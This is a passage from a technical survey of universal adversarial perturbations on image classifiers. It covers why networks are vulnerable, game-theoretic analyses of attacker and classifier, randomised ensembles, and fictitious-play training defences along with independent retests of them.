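Most of the useful signal was gone once groups reached 32 images, while recognisable shapes appeared only from about 64. Restricting each group to images of a single class barely helped, giving an accuracy of 23.9%. So a universal perturbation is a feature in the sense that the attacked network responds to it, but it contains only a small part of what distinguishes real birds from other things. Repetition may explain some of the gap, since a network that sees the same pattern on many pictures can learn that exact pattern instead of anything more general.

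According to the theory behind this test, adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label but are easy to disturb. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that this theory leaves out adversarial examples that do not directly use such patterns. Although the objection concerns perturbations made for individual inputs, it is a reason not to assume that every successful perturbation contains a hidden feature.

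### What training does in two-layer networks

Both accounts start from a finished network and don't say why training should produce one with this weakness. For small networks, there is a proof. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and two labels:

N(x) = Σ vⱼ · max( 0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ )

The label is the sign of N(x). Hidden unit j is active only if wⱼ·x + bⱼ is above zero. An active unit adds to the output if vⱼ is positive and subtracts from it if vⱼ is negative.

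Suppose there are d training inputs in d dimensions, all of length √d and all perpendicular to one another, and half of them have each label. Give each input xⱼ its own hidden unit, with vⱼ equal to the label yⱼ (1 or −1). Two settings of the remaining weights both produce outputs of exactly 1 and −1 on the training inputs:

- **Robust:** wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and bⱼ = −1. Each input activates its own unit and is far from activating any other, so a perturbation shorter than √d/2 cannot change the label.
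- **Fragile:** wⱼ = xⱼ/d and bⱼ = 0. Each input activates its own unit and sits exactly at the threshold of all the others.

In the fragile network, let z = (4/d)·Σ yⱼxⱼ. Subtracting z from a positive input switches on all the negative units. Each contributes only 4/d, but there are d/2 of them, so together they lower the output by 2, from 1 to roughly −1. Adding z to a negative input has the opposite effect. The length of z is 4 in any dimension, whereas the robust network with d = 10,000 withstands any perturbation shorter than 50.

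Training favours fragile networks because their weights are smaller. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent with very small steps, once it fits the training data, heads towards weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for being the smallest weights that give every training input an output of at least 1 with the correct sign. Vardi's team proved that every two-layer network meeting these conditions is fragile, however wide it is, if the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and not too numerous. The perturbation that fools the network points along Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the training inputs weighted by their labels. If each label has a fixed share of the m inputs, the perturbation's length is at most of order √(d/m). In tests on synthetic data, the same method worked with far more inputs than the theorem allows, and changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

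This first result covers only the training inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to new inputs drawn from k clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. The perturbation now points along the label-weighted sum of the cluster centres, and the length it needs is at most of order √(d/k). A network that withstands perturbations of length √d/8 exists, but training does not find it. The trained network generalises well, but each of its answers depends on all k clusters, so an attacker can combine small changes along all of them. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses gradient descent itself on similar data and shows that the hidden units learn averages of the clusters' features, which are easier to disturb than the separate features.

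Neither theorem establishes that a universal perturbation exists. Vardi's and Frei's teams each compare their vector to one, but note that it works only "up to sign". Subtracting z from every input flips the classification of the positive ones but pushes the negative ones further from the boundary, as in the two-class linear example. The proofs explain how training can create one weak direction for all inputs, but not how one fixed vector fools a deep network with a thousand labels on most images.

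### Where the accounts agree and conflict

All of these explanations trace the weakness to a few directions that many inputs share. The geometric and feature accounts seem to describe the same directions. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, repeated the curvature calculation separately for each class and moved images along the directions they found. Adding faint diamond stripes to a picture of a deer, or to almost any other picture, made a CIFAR-10 network classify it as a frog. Networks thus use the strongly curved directions to identify classes, while flat directions have little effect on the label.

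Jetley and colleagues also found that the network uses these directions to classify ordinary images. The geometric follow-up had recommended that designers suppress the shared curved directions as a defence, but Jetley's evidence indicates that a network that ignores them also loses accuracy.

The KAIST team and Jetley's team disagree about why a perturbation works. Jetley's team argues that the perturbation behaves like a feature because it follows a curved direction. The KAIST team argues that it contains a feature itself and that the shape of the boundary need not matter. The speech sounds that Vadillo's team made without recordings support the KAIST view, because the search used no boundary near any real input. The LeNet experiment supports the curvature view, but it compared curved directions only with boundary normals, not with patterns chosen to be recognisable.

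Reversing the perturbation would be a more direct test. If curvature explains the fooling, −v should fool the network about as often as v and send images to much the same labels, because a sideways step in either direction leaves the disk. If v is a feature, −v is a different pattern, with light and dark exchanged, and there is no reason to expect the network to assign it to the same class. In the flat two-class picture, −v flips exactly the inputs that v does not. Jetley's team found that the score for the target class rose in both directions, but they had selected their directions for curvature. A fairer test would reverse a perturbation from an ordinary gradient search, which takes only one more pass through the held-out images.

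## The game between attacker and classifier

A network's owner can choose the weights with attacks in mind, and how much damage a universal perturbation does then depends on which side commits first. In the game that describes this, the attacker picks a perturbation v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε, the classifier picks a network f from a family F, and the payoff is the average loss over n labelled images:

R(f, v) = (1/n) · Σ L(f, xᵢ + v, yᵢ)

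In this zero-sum game, the attacker wants R to be high and the classifier's owner wants it to be low. The payoff doesn't include performance on clean images, although most owners care about that too.

### The order of play

In robust training, the classifier commits first. The owner releases a network, attackers can study it for as long as they like, and the owner prepares for the worst perturbation they could find:

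min over f of max over v of R(f, v)

Shafahi and colleagues train networks on this problem. A gradient search for a perturbation addresses only the inner maximization over v, with the network held fixed.

The attacker commits first when a perturbation has to work on networks that the attacker has not seen:

max over v of min over f of R(f, v)

*Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) uses this order to study transfer. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) interprets the per-input version in the same way. This order is a harsh test of transfer because f is the network in the family most robust to v, rather than an arbitrary unseen network.

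Knowing the opponent's choice can only help, so the max-min value is never above the min-max value. If both players choose at once and may randomise, the value lies between the two or equals one of them. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove this for per-input attacks. (A Stackelberg game is one in which one player commits before the other.)

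Gao and colleagues call the attacker-first version the "universal adversary game" and use "universal" to mean that the attacker's rule has to work against every network with a given structure. Unlike a universal perturbation, this rule gives each image its own perturbation.

### An example with one threshold

The order of play can matter a great deal even when the classifier has only one number to choose. Suppose there are two inputs, −1 in the negative class and +1 in the positive class. The classifier labels an input positive if it is above a threshold t. The attacker adds the same shift v, anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5, to both inputs, and the payoff is the share of inputs misclassified.

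After the shift, the inputs are at v − 1 and v + 1. If the threshold t is less than 1 away from v, it lies between them and the classifier gets both right, so the error is 0. If t is more than 1 away, both inputs fall on the same side of it and the classifier gets exactly one wrong, so the error is 1/2.

If the attacker commits first, the classifier can set t = v. This puts the threshold midway between the shifted inputs, so the error is 0 for every v.

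If the classifier commits to a threshold t first, the attacker shifts the inputs away from it. The attacker uses a shift of −1.5 when t is zero or positive and a shift of 1.5 when t is negative. The shift is then always at least 1.5 away from t, and the error is 1/2 for every threshold.

Now suppose neither player sees the other's choice. The classifier picks t = 0.75 or t = −0.75 with equal probability. Shifts below −0.25 cause an error at the first threshold and shifts above 0.25 cause an error at the second, but no allowed shift does both. The attacker therefore succeeds at most half the time, and the expected error is at most 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

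The attacker can guarantee the same amount by tossing a coin to choose between shifts of 1.5 and −1.5. No threshold withstands both shifts, because it would have to be above 0.5 and also below −0.5, so the expected error is at least 1/4. Since each player can guarantee 1/4, that is the value of the game, and the two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium.

The threshold t = 0, the obvious choice for clean inputs, does poorly against an attacker who chooses between the two shifts by coin toss, because it fails against both. The two thresholds that the classifier randomises between also label the clean inputs correctly, so randomising does not reduce clean accuracy in this example.

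### Cancelling a known perturbation

The classifier can follow the shift in much more general settings. Choi and Farnia consider families that are closed under input shifts, meaning that if f is in the family, so is the network that computes f(x + b), for any vector b. They prove that the lowest loss such a family can reach is the same for every v, including zero.

To see why, let f be the best network for clean images. The network g(x) = f(x − v) is also in the family, and g(xᵢ + v) = f(xᵢ), so g does as well on the perturbed images as f does on the clean ones. The lowest loss under v is therefore no higher than the lowest clean loss. It is also no lower, because if f′ is the best network for the perturbed images, then h(x) = f′(x + v) is in the family and does equally well on the clean ones.

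A fully connected network can make this change in its first layer, which computes Wx + c with weights W and biases c. Replacing c with c − Wv cancels v exactly. A vision transformer can do the same if it learns a separate vector to add to each patch. A standard convolutional network generally can't, because it uses the same biases at every position in the image, so it would need an extra layer that subtracts a stored copy of v. Clipping also prevents exact cancellation, because subtracting v from a clipped pixel doesn't restore its original value.

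The theorem shows that a defender who knows the exact perturbation can undo it. But a network that subtracts v from every input also shifts the clean ones by −v, which may be just as harmful. In the threshold example, setting t = 1.5 cancels a shift of 1.5 but mislabels the clean input at +1.

Choi and Farnia offer the theorem as a reason universal perturbations transfer poorly, but it is weak evidence for that. Nothing about training a network on ordinary photographs would teach it to subtract v. In their own ImageNet tests, perturbations from an ordinary gradient search had fooling rates of 10.5% to 63.9% on networks other than the one used to compute them. So the theorem shows that no perturbation is guaranteed to work on every network in the family, but it doesn't predict how well a perturbation will work on a typical one.

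### A single perturbation in equilibrium

The second half of Choi and Farnia's theorem states that no Nash equilibrium has a non-zero pure perturbation (a single v that the attacker always plays), but their proof supports a weaker conclusion.

Let m be the lowest loss the family can reach on clean images. By the cancellation result, m is also the lowest loss it can reach under any v. Suppose the attacker always plays v* and the classifier plays a mix P of networks, with expected loss R(P, v) under a perturbation v. If this is an equilibrium, then:

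1. The classifier cannot do better against v*, so R(P, v*) = m.
2. The attacker cannot do better than v*, so R(P, v) ≤ m for every v within the budget.
3. No mix of networks can have a loss below m, so R(P, v) = m for every v within the budget.

The classifier's mixed strategy therefore does equally well against every allowed perturbation, including no perturbation. This means that the attacker cannot do any damage. It is not a contradiction, although Choi and Farnia treat it as one.

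The threshold example is a counterexample if the shifts are limited to 0.5. The threshold t = 0 then classifies both inputs correctly under every allowed shift, so every allowed shift is a best response to it. The pair t = 0 and v = 0.5 is therefore an equilibrium with a non-zero pure perturbation, even though the family of all thresholds is closed under shifts. This does not depend on the jump in the error count, because the continuous loss max(0, 1 − 2y(x − t)), with y equal to 1 or −1, is also zero at t = 0 for both inputs and every shift up to 0.5.

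The proof shows that an attacker who always uses the same perturbation in equilibrium does no better than one who leaves the images alone. An attacker who does damage in equilibrium must therefore randomise. With shifts of up to 1.5, the equilibrium error is 1/4 and the clean error is 0, so the attacker must randomise between at least two shifts.

The original claim would hold if using a perturbation carried a small penalty, such as the risk of detection. Against the classifier's mixed strategy, a zero perturbation does at least as much damage as v*, so the attacker would do better to switch to zero and avoid the penalty.

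### When mixed equilibria exist

Gao and colleagues rely on Glicksberg's theorem, which guarantees a mixed equilibrium if both players choose from compact sets and the payoff is continuous. For lists of numbers, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its own boundary. The norm ball of allowed perturbations is compact, and so is the set of networks if every weight must stay between −E and E. Without such limits, the cross-entropy loss can keep falling towards zero as the weights grow, and the classifier may have no best response.

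The loss of an ordinary network changes continuously with its weights and its input, so the universal game on a finite set of images meets these conditions if the weights are bounded. A family of networks with bounded weights isn't closed under every shift, but an attacker who commits first still gains nothing if the family contains the best clean network and the versions of it that cancel each allowed perturbation.

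The error rate jumps when an input crosses the boundary, so it is not continuous, and Glicksberg's theorem doesn't cover the threshold game, although that game does have an equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't cover robust training as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formulates it, with classification error as the payoff. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for per-input attacks, the game has the same value whichever player moves first, provided both can randomise. The result holds when the payoff is the error rate, with ties counted as errors. It guarantees pairs of strategies as close to an equilibrium as one likes, and an exact equilibrium under somewhat stronger conditions.

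None of these theorems bounds the number of networks the classifier may have to mix. With a continuous loss and compact sets, a finite mix can come as close as desired to the equilibrium, but it could require far too many networks to train.

### Randomised classifiers

A randomised classifier has several networks and picks one at random for each input. The main experiments on these classifiers have used per-input attacks.

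In the game that Pinot and colleagues study, the attacker moves each input separately and incurs a penalty, either for each input moved or for the distance moved. They prove that this game has no pure equilibrium. The best attack moves only the inputs that are close enough to cross the boundary. The classifier's best response is to relabel the strips those inputs left, which makes the attack no longer optimal.

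They also prove that a mix can beat any single network. If h₂ is the best response to the best attack on a network h₁, then choosing randomly between the two, with enough weight on h₁, gives a strictly lower risk under attack than using h₁ alone. On CIFAR-10, they gave 80% of the weight to a network trained on adversarial examples and 20% to a second one trained on attacks against the first. The mix had 55% accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training, and 80% clean accuracy, compared with 83%.

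A best single network can exist even when the game has no pure equilibrium. Gao and colleagues prove that if the weights are bounded and the classifier commits first, some network in the family has the lowest worst-case loss. A mix of networks may have an even lower worst-case loss.

Meunier and colleagues give a small example in which two classifiers each fail on every input under attack, but choosing between them by coin toss reduces the failure rate to three quarters. The gain was much smaller on the real images of CIFAR-10, where their random mixtures of networks beat a single adversarially trained network by just over one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

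### Weak attacks on randomised ensembles

Pinot's 13-point gain did not hold up under better attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, trace the problem to how researchers had adapted PGD to a mix of networks. The adapted attack follows the gradient of the expected loss, a weighted average of the networks' gradients. This average can point in a direction that fools none of the networks.

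Suppose a mix has two linear classifiers whose boundaries are at right angles, each 0.9 from the input, and the ℓ2 budget is 1. A step of length 1 straight towards either boundary crosses it and fools the mix half the time. The averaged gradient points midway between the two, so a step of length 1 in that direction moves only about 0.71 towards each boundary and crosses neither. The test would measure 100% accuracy on this input, when the true accuracy under attack is at most 50%.

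Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time. For each network, it computes a step that would fool it and keeps the step only if the average accuracy of the mix does not rise. On CIFAR-10, with five network architectures, ARC reduced the accuracy of Pinot's mixes to below that of a single adversarially trained network.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, reached a similar conclusion using other attacks. They compared Pinot's and Meunier's methods with their own, which updates both the networks and their probabilities during training. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. One attack raises the cross-entropy loss, the other targets the gaps between logits, and the last column combines the two.

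| Classifier | Clean | Cross-entropy attack | Logit-gap attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 80.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Pinot's mix of two | 80.6% | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Meunier's mix of four | 79.2% | 50.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Xie's mix of four | 81.6% | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% |

Pinot's mix does best against the cross-entropy attack, the kind used to train it, and worst against the other attack. Meunier's small advantage has disappeared. Xie's mix of four networks scores 1.8 points higher than the single network, but each training step takes more than four times as long. Even that gain may be overstated, because Xie and colleagues tested with an adapted version of PGD rather than ARC.

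*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) proves an exact condition for when mixing two networks helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each network, and let p be the share on which the attacker can fool either network on its own, but not both with the same perturbation. Mixing helps only if p is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best mix is then 50:50, with a risk of (η₁ + η₂ − p)/2. For example, if the shares are 50% and 55% and p is 20%, the mix fails on 42.5% of inputs. An unequal split such as Pinot's 80:20 can never be the only best choice.

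In practice p tends to be small because perturbations often transfer between networks. The threshold example is unusually favourable because no shift fools both thresholds. These results don't establish how much mixing would help against universal perturbations, but transfer is an obstacle there too. If one perturbation fools every network in the mix on the same images, drawing a network at random doesn't protect those images.

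Randomising also protects less when the attacker can try again. In the threshold example, a shift of 1.5 fools the classifier on the input at −1 with probability 1/2. If the classifier draws a new threshold for each query, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 7/8. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports this effect for randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. Its accuracy under attack fell as the attacker got more tries, while that of a version without randomness stayed constant. Anyone testing a randomised defence should therefore report how many attempts the attacker gets.

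### When the players take turns

The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is to let each player respond to the other's latest move. In the threshold game with shifts of up to 1.5, this process never converges. Suppose the classifier starts at t = 0 and the attacker plays 1.5. The classifier moves to t = 1.5, the attacker switches to −1.5, the classifier moves to t = −1.5, and the attacker returns to 1.5. The error is 1/2 after each of the attacker's moves and 0 after each of the classifier's. An owner who tested the classifier just after each retraining, and only against the latest known perturbation, would measure zero error every time.

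Taking turns can fail even if a pure equilibrium exists. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study linear classifiers under per-input attacks, without Pinot's penalty on the attacker. They prove that their game has a pure equilibrium, so Pinot's result depends on the penalty.

Alternating best responses may not reach the equilibrium. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker moves the averages to −0.2 and 0.2, and retraining makes the weight negative. The attacker then moves the averages to 0.4 and −0.4, and retraining makes the weight positive again. At the equilibrium, the classifier ignores the feature. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough weak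 features of this kind, and enough regularisation, alternating training never converges. Fictitious play is meant to avoid such cycles by having each player respond to the average of the opponent's past moves instead of the latest one.

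## Fictitious play between attacker and classifier

The first attempt to train a network against universal perturbations had much the same problem as the classifier in the threshold game. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten perturbations for the network VGG-F, added one of them at random to about half of the training images, and trained the network for five more epochs, or passes through the training set. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling ratio of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the fooling ratio rose to 80.0%. Further rounds did not improve on 76.2%.

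Two explanations fit these numbers. The network may have lost its resistance to the first ten perturbations while learning the second ten, or ten perturbations per round may be too few for it to learn much resistance to others. Testing the twice-retrained network on the first ten would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. Fictitious play directly addresses the first problem because the classifier keeps training on every past perturbation.

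### Responding to the opponent's average

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way to compute an equilibrium by playing a game repeatedly. Each player counts the opponent's past actions, treats the counts as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. The answer is each player's action counts divided by the number of rounds, rather than the last pair of actions.

In the threshold game, the equilibrium error is 1/4, and a shift more than 1 away from the threshold causes an error of 1/2. A classifier that trains only on the latest shift jumps between thresholds of 1.5 and −1.5. Under fictitious play, its threshold starts at 0 after training on the clean inputs, which count as a shift of 0. Suppose the attacker moves first in each round, and each player breaks ties by picking a move that beats the opponent's latest one.

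| Round | Attacker's shift | Classifier's threshold | Worst-case error of a random draw from all thresholds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0.30 |

In round 1, any threshold between 0.5 and 1 works for shifts of both 0 and 1.5, and the classifier plays the midpoint, 0.75. The attacker replies with −1.5, which causes errors at both thresholds played so far. No threshold works for all three shifts, but 0.75 and −0.75 each work for two, and the tie rule selects −0.75.

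The newest threshold keeps changing, and an attacker who knows it can always cause an error of 1/2. The mix converges, and after an even number n of rounds its worst-case error is 1/4 + 1/(4(n + 1)), which is 0.273 after 10 rounds and 0.252 after 100. The attacker's counts approach an even split between 1.5 and −1.5. Because the clean inputs stay in the classifier's memory, every threshold in the table also labels them correctly, unlike thresholds of 1.5 and −1.5.

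The classifier has to draw one of the thresholds at random. Averaging their values instead would give 0 after every even round, and a threshold of 0 fails against both shifts.

### How fast it converges

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every finite zero-sum game, the strategies produced by fictitious play approach the set of equilibria. The usual measure of progress is the duality gap, which is the most the attacker could get against the classifier's mix minus the least the classifier could concede against the attacker's mix. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium. After round 4 above, it is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

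If one player has m actions and the other has n, then by Robinson's argument the gap after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, so reducing this bound to a tenth takes 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2). At that rate, the same reduction would take only 100 times as many rounds.

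In rock-paper-scissors, the gap shrinks at Karlin's rate. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) works through the sequence, in which both players choose the first action once, the second three times, the third five times, and so on. The runs grow because a longer history takes more plays to outweigh. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the gap is about 0.044 after 900 rounds and 0.0044 after 90,000.

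Daskalakis and Pan disproved the strong form of Karlin's conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), using a game with n actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n). Their example depends on an adversary breaking every tie between best responses. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) argued that the conjecture was probably true under a fixed tie-breaking rule, and such a rule does restore the faster rate in Daskalakis and Pan's game.

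Wang then found a ten-action game in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), even without ties after the first round. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in each copy cancels progress in the others. In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. With 20 actions per player (k = 4), cutting the gap to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The proof checker Lean has verified the construction. It is still unknown how slow the worst game with a given number of actions is, and which kinds of games meet Karlin's rate.

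Nobody has shown where the game between an attacker and a neural network falls in this range. The game also has infinitely many actions, which Robinson's theorem doesn't cover, although Balcan and colleagues cite extensions of fictitious play to infinite action sets. Restricting perturbations to whole grey levels makes their number finite, but a budget of 16 still allows 33³⁰⁷² of them on a CIFAR-10 image, which is too many for Robinson's bound to be useful.

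Fictitious play is slow because each new move changes the average so little. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) describes it as a standard optimisation method, Frank–Wolfe, with a step size of 1/(t + 1), so the response in round 50 has a weight of about 2% however good it is. Even at Karlin's rate, 45 rounds would shrink the gap by a factor of only about 7, which is slow when every round involves training a network.

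### The algorithm of Pérolat and colleagues

Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a paper from DeepMind and Google Brain, applied fictitious play to universal perturbations. As before, let R(f, v) be the average loss of network f on the training images with v added to each. The process starts from an initial network f₀ and the clean images, which correspond to v₀ = 0. In round n:

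- the attacker picks the vₙ that maximises (1/n) · Σ R(fᵢ, v), summed over the past networks f₀ to fₙ₋₁
- the classifier picks the fₙ that minimises (1/n) · Σ R(f, vᵢ), summed over the past perturbations v₀ to vₙ₋₁

At the end, the classifier answers each query with a network drawn at random from f₀ to fₙ, all equally likely.

Storing the perturbations is cheap, because each takes no more room than one picture. Storing the networks is not, since all of them have to be in memory when the classifier is in use. Pérolat and colleagues therefore keep a single network. They reason that each past network fᵢ minimised its own averaged loss, so they train the single network to minimise the average of those losses:

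(1/(n + 1)) · Σ Cᵢ(f), for i from 0 to n

Here Cᵢ is the loss that the classifier minimised in round i, and C₀ is the loss on clean images. The practical algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Train the network for several thousand steps of gradient descent on this loss, using the clean images and all stored perturbations.
2. Compute a universal perturbation that fools the network as it now stands, and add it to the store.

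The second step uses projected gradient ascent. Unlike the usual version, it takes the sign of each image's gradient before averaging over the batch, so every image counts equally in determining the direction in which each entry of v moves.

### What the single network gives up

Robinson's theorem guarantees convergence to an equilibrium for the mix of all past networks, so the guarantee is lost when the shortcut replaces that mix with one network. A network that minimises an average of losses does not behave like an average of the networks that minimised each one. In the threshold game, the shortcut loses the whole benefit of mixing, because any threshold used alone has a worst-case error of 1/2. A neural network is far more flexible than a threshold, and one network might resist every allowed perturbation, but the theory of fictitious play does not guarantee that training will find it.

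The practical algorithm also changes the attacker's step, so that each new perturbation only has to fool the current network rather than the average of the past networks. The attacker and classifier therefore take turns as usual, but only the classifier's step takes the opponent's earlier moves into account.

The memory is also uneven. In true fictitious play, the classifier gives every past perturbation the same weight. In the shortcut's loss, vⱼ appears only in the terms for rounds after j, so its weight is

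(1/(n + 1)) · ( 1/(j + 1) + 1/(j + 2) + … + 1/n )

with an extra 1/(n + 1) for the clean images. In round 4, the clean images have 62% of the weight, and the three stored perturbations have 22%, 12% and 5%, from oldest to newest. By round 45, the oldest perturbation has about 150 times the weight of the newest. If the team's code follows the printed formula, the network trains least on the patterns that most recently fooled it.

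### Experiments on three datasets and on patches

Pérolat and colleagues tested the method with ℓ∞ budgets of 16 grey levels on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and 24 on ImageNet. They used a network with 11 convolutional layers for both CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They compared the method with ordinary training and with per-input adversarial training, in which half of the loss came from clean images and half from images attacked with PGD.

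The paper plots accuracy at the end of each round, both on clean pictures and under the newest universal perturbation, but gives no exact figures to compare with other work. On CIFAR-10, fictitious play had slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary training and higher clean accuracy than adversarial training, and it was the only one of the three to resist the perturbation. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under attack almost matched its clean accuracy. The paper presents the ImageNet curves as evidence that the method scales but discusses them little otherwise.

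The team also trained against adversarial patches, visible discs that replace part of the picture instead of changing all of it slightly. The attacker optimises one disc over random positions, rotations and sizes, so that it works wherever it is placed. The discs had a diameter of 0.4 times the image size on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 times on ImageNet, or about 13% and 20% of the picture's area. Fictitious play again produced far more robust classifiers than ordinary training, with a small loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Ordinary training was the only baseline, because the team knew of no earlier defence against patches.

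Testing with the newest perturbation is fair in that the network has not yet trained on it, but this perturbation comes from the same search, with the same settings, as all the earlier ones. A network can learn to defeat a particular search without becoming robust. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) describes a network trained against one continually updated patch. Its accuracy was 41% under attacks that started from random noise but only 9% under attacks that started from a piece of a real picture. Pérolat's curves would look much the same whether the network resisted all perturbations or only those that the search used in training tends to find.

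### Does ordinary adversarial training fail?

The paper's most surprising result is that per-input adversarial training gave no protection on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16. Pérolat and colleagues attribute this to the size of the perturbation, which is larger than defences usually face. The paper gives no separate budget for the adversarial examples used in training, so the network may have trained on smaller perturbations than it was tested on.

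Other teams got much better results from the same kind of training. A CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues trained on PGD examples kept 86.1% accuracy under a universal attack with a budget of 8, just below its clean accuracy of 87.25%. This result doesn't directly contradict Pérolat's finding, because the experiment used half the attack budget and a different network.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, come closer to a direct test. They looked for the smallest budget at which a universal perturbation causes errors on 75% of CIFAR-10 images. This budget was 14.9 for an undefended ResNet-20. It was 42.3 after adversarial training with a budget of 8 and an equal split between clean and attacked images, with a clean accuracy of 85.4%. Training with a budget of only 2 was enough to raise it from 14.9 to 30.6.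 A stronger search might lower the figures for the trained networks, but both are well above 16.

Adversarial training gives only partial protection on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. With a universal budget of 20, Metzen and colleagues found that it kept 21% accuracy under the worst of four attacks, compared with 3% for ordinary training. The baseline's total failure at budget 16 therefore probably reflects how Pérolat's team trained or configured it, and their curves exaggerate the advantage of fictitious play.

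### An independent retest

Mummadi and colleagues also tested the fictitious play defence on CIFAR-10. They trained for 45 epochs, computed one new universal perturbation at the start of each, and drew training perturbations evenly from all those computed so far. Their main test was a universal gradient attack. Against it, both ordinary adversarial training and their own method, shared adversarial training, produced more robust networks than fictitious play at the same clean accuracy. Shared adversarial training computes one perturbation for a group of up to 64 images. They report that shared training with groups of 64 also beat fictitious play under attacks from the 2017 algorithm, but they make no such claim for ordinary adversarial training.

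The comparison is limited because Mummadi's team tried 36 combinations of settings for each version of adversarial training but only one for fictitious play. They also acknowledge that they did not reproduce Pérolat's setup exactly, although their version reached a similar balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

Fictitious play was also about 20 times slower in the retest, at 3,840 seconds per epoch against 189. Much of the difference probably comes from the search, since Mummadi's team ran the slow 2017 algorithm on the entire training set once per epoch. With the settings Pérolat's team lists for CIFAR-10, the search would add much less computation. Each round has 10,000 training steps on batches of 256 images and 20,000 attack steps on batches of 100, so the search adds a little under 80% to the number of images processed.

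### A new perturbation at every step

Pérolat and colleagues considered a more obvious baseline, adversarial training with a universal perturbation in place of the per-input ones. They rejected it as unfeasible because every batch would need a new universal perturbation, which takes several orders of magnitude longer to compute than per-input perturbations. Their own search processes two million images per perturbation, while a seven-step PGD attack on a batch of 256 processes about 1,800, so the claim is reasonable if each search starts from scratch.

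Shafahi and colleagues replied that it doesn't have to. The network changes very little from one batch to the next, so universal adversarial training carries the same perturbation along and gives it one gradient step per batch. This took about a quarter of the computation of PGD training and kept 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. (Their paper also says that Pérolat's method computes a new universal perturbation after every training step. It does so only once per round, precisely because of the cost.)

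The reply solves the problem of cost but drops the memory that was the point of fictitious play. Metzen and colleagues tested what happens as a result. They attacked each network from random starting points, and also from the strongest perturbations found against earlier versions of the same network. These are the accuracies on Tiny ImageNet with a budget of 20:

| Training | Clean | Random start | Start from earlier perturbations | Worst of four attacks |
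|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Per-input adversarial | 48% | 33% | 27% | 21% |
| One evolving perturbation | 46% | 23% | 17% | 17% |
| 1,000 stored perturbations | 48% | 42% | 39% | 39% |

When the classifier is trained against one evolving perturbation, its accuracy is six points lower under an attack that starts from earlier perturbations than under one that starts fresh. Some old perturbations, or close variants of them, still fool the trained network even though a fresh search doesn't find them. A memory of past perturbations should prevent this kind of forgetting.

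Metzen's own method, in the last row, keeps 1,000 perturbations, each with its own target class. For every training image, it draws five of them, picks the one with the highest loss and improves it with five gradient steps. The network trains on the improved version, and the stored one moves a quarter of the way towards it. The stored perturbations therefore adapt as the network changes, whereas fictitious play leaves old ones as they were. Metzen and colleagues argue that a network can overfit to Pérolat's pool because it grows so slowly.

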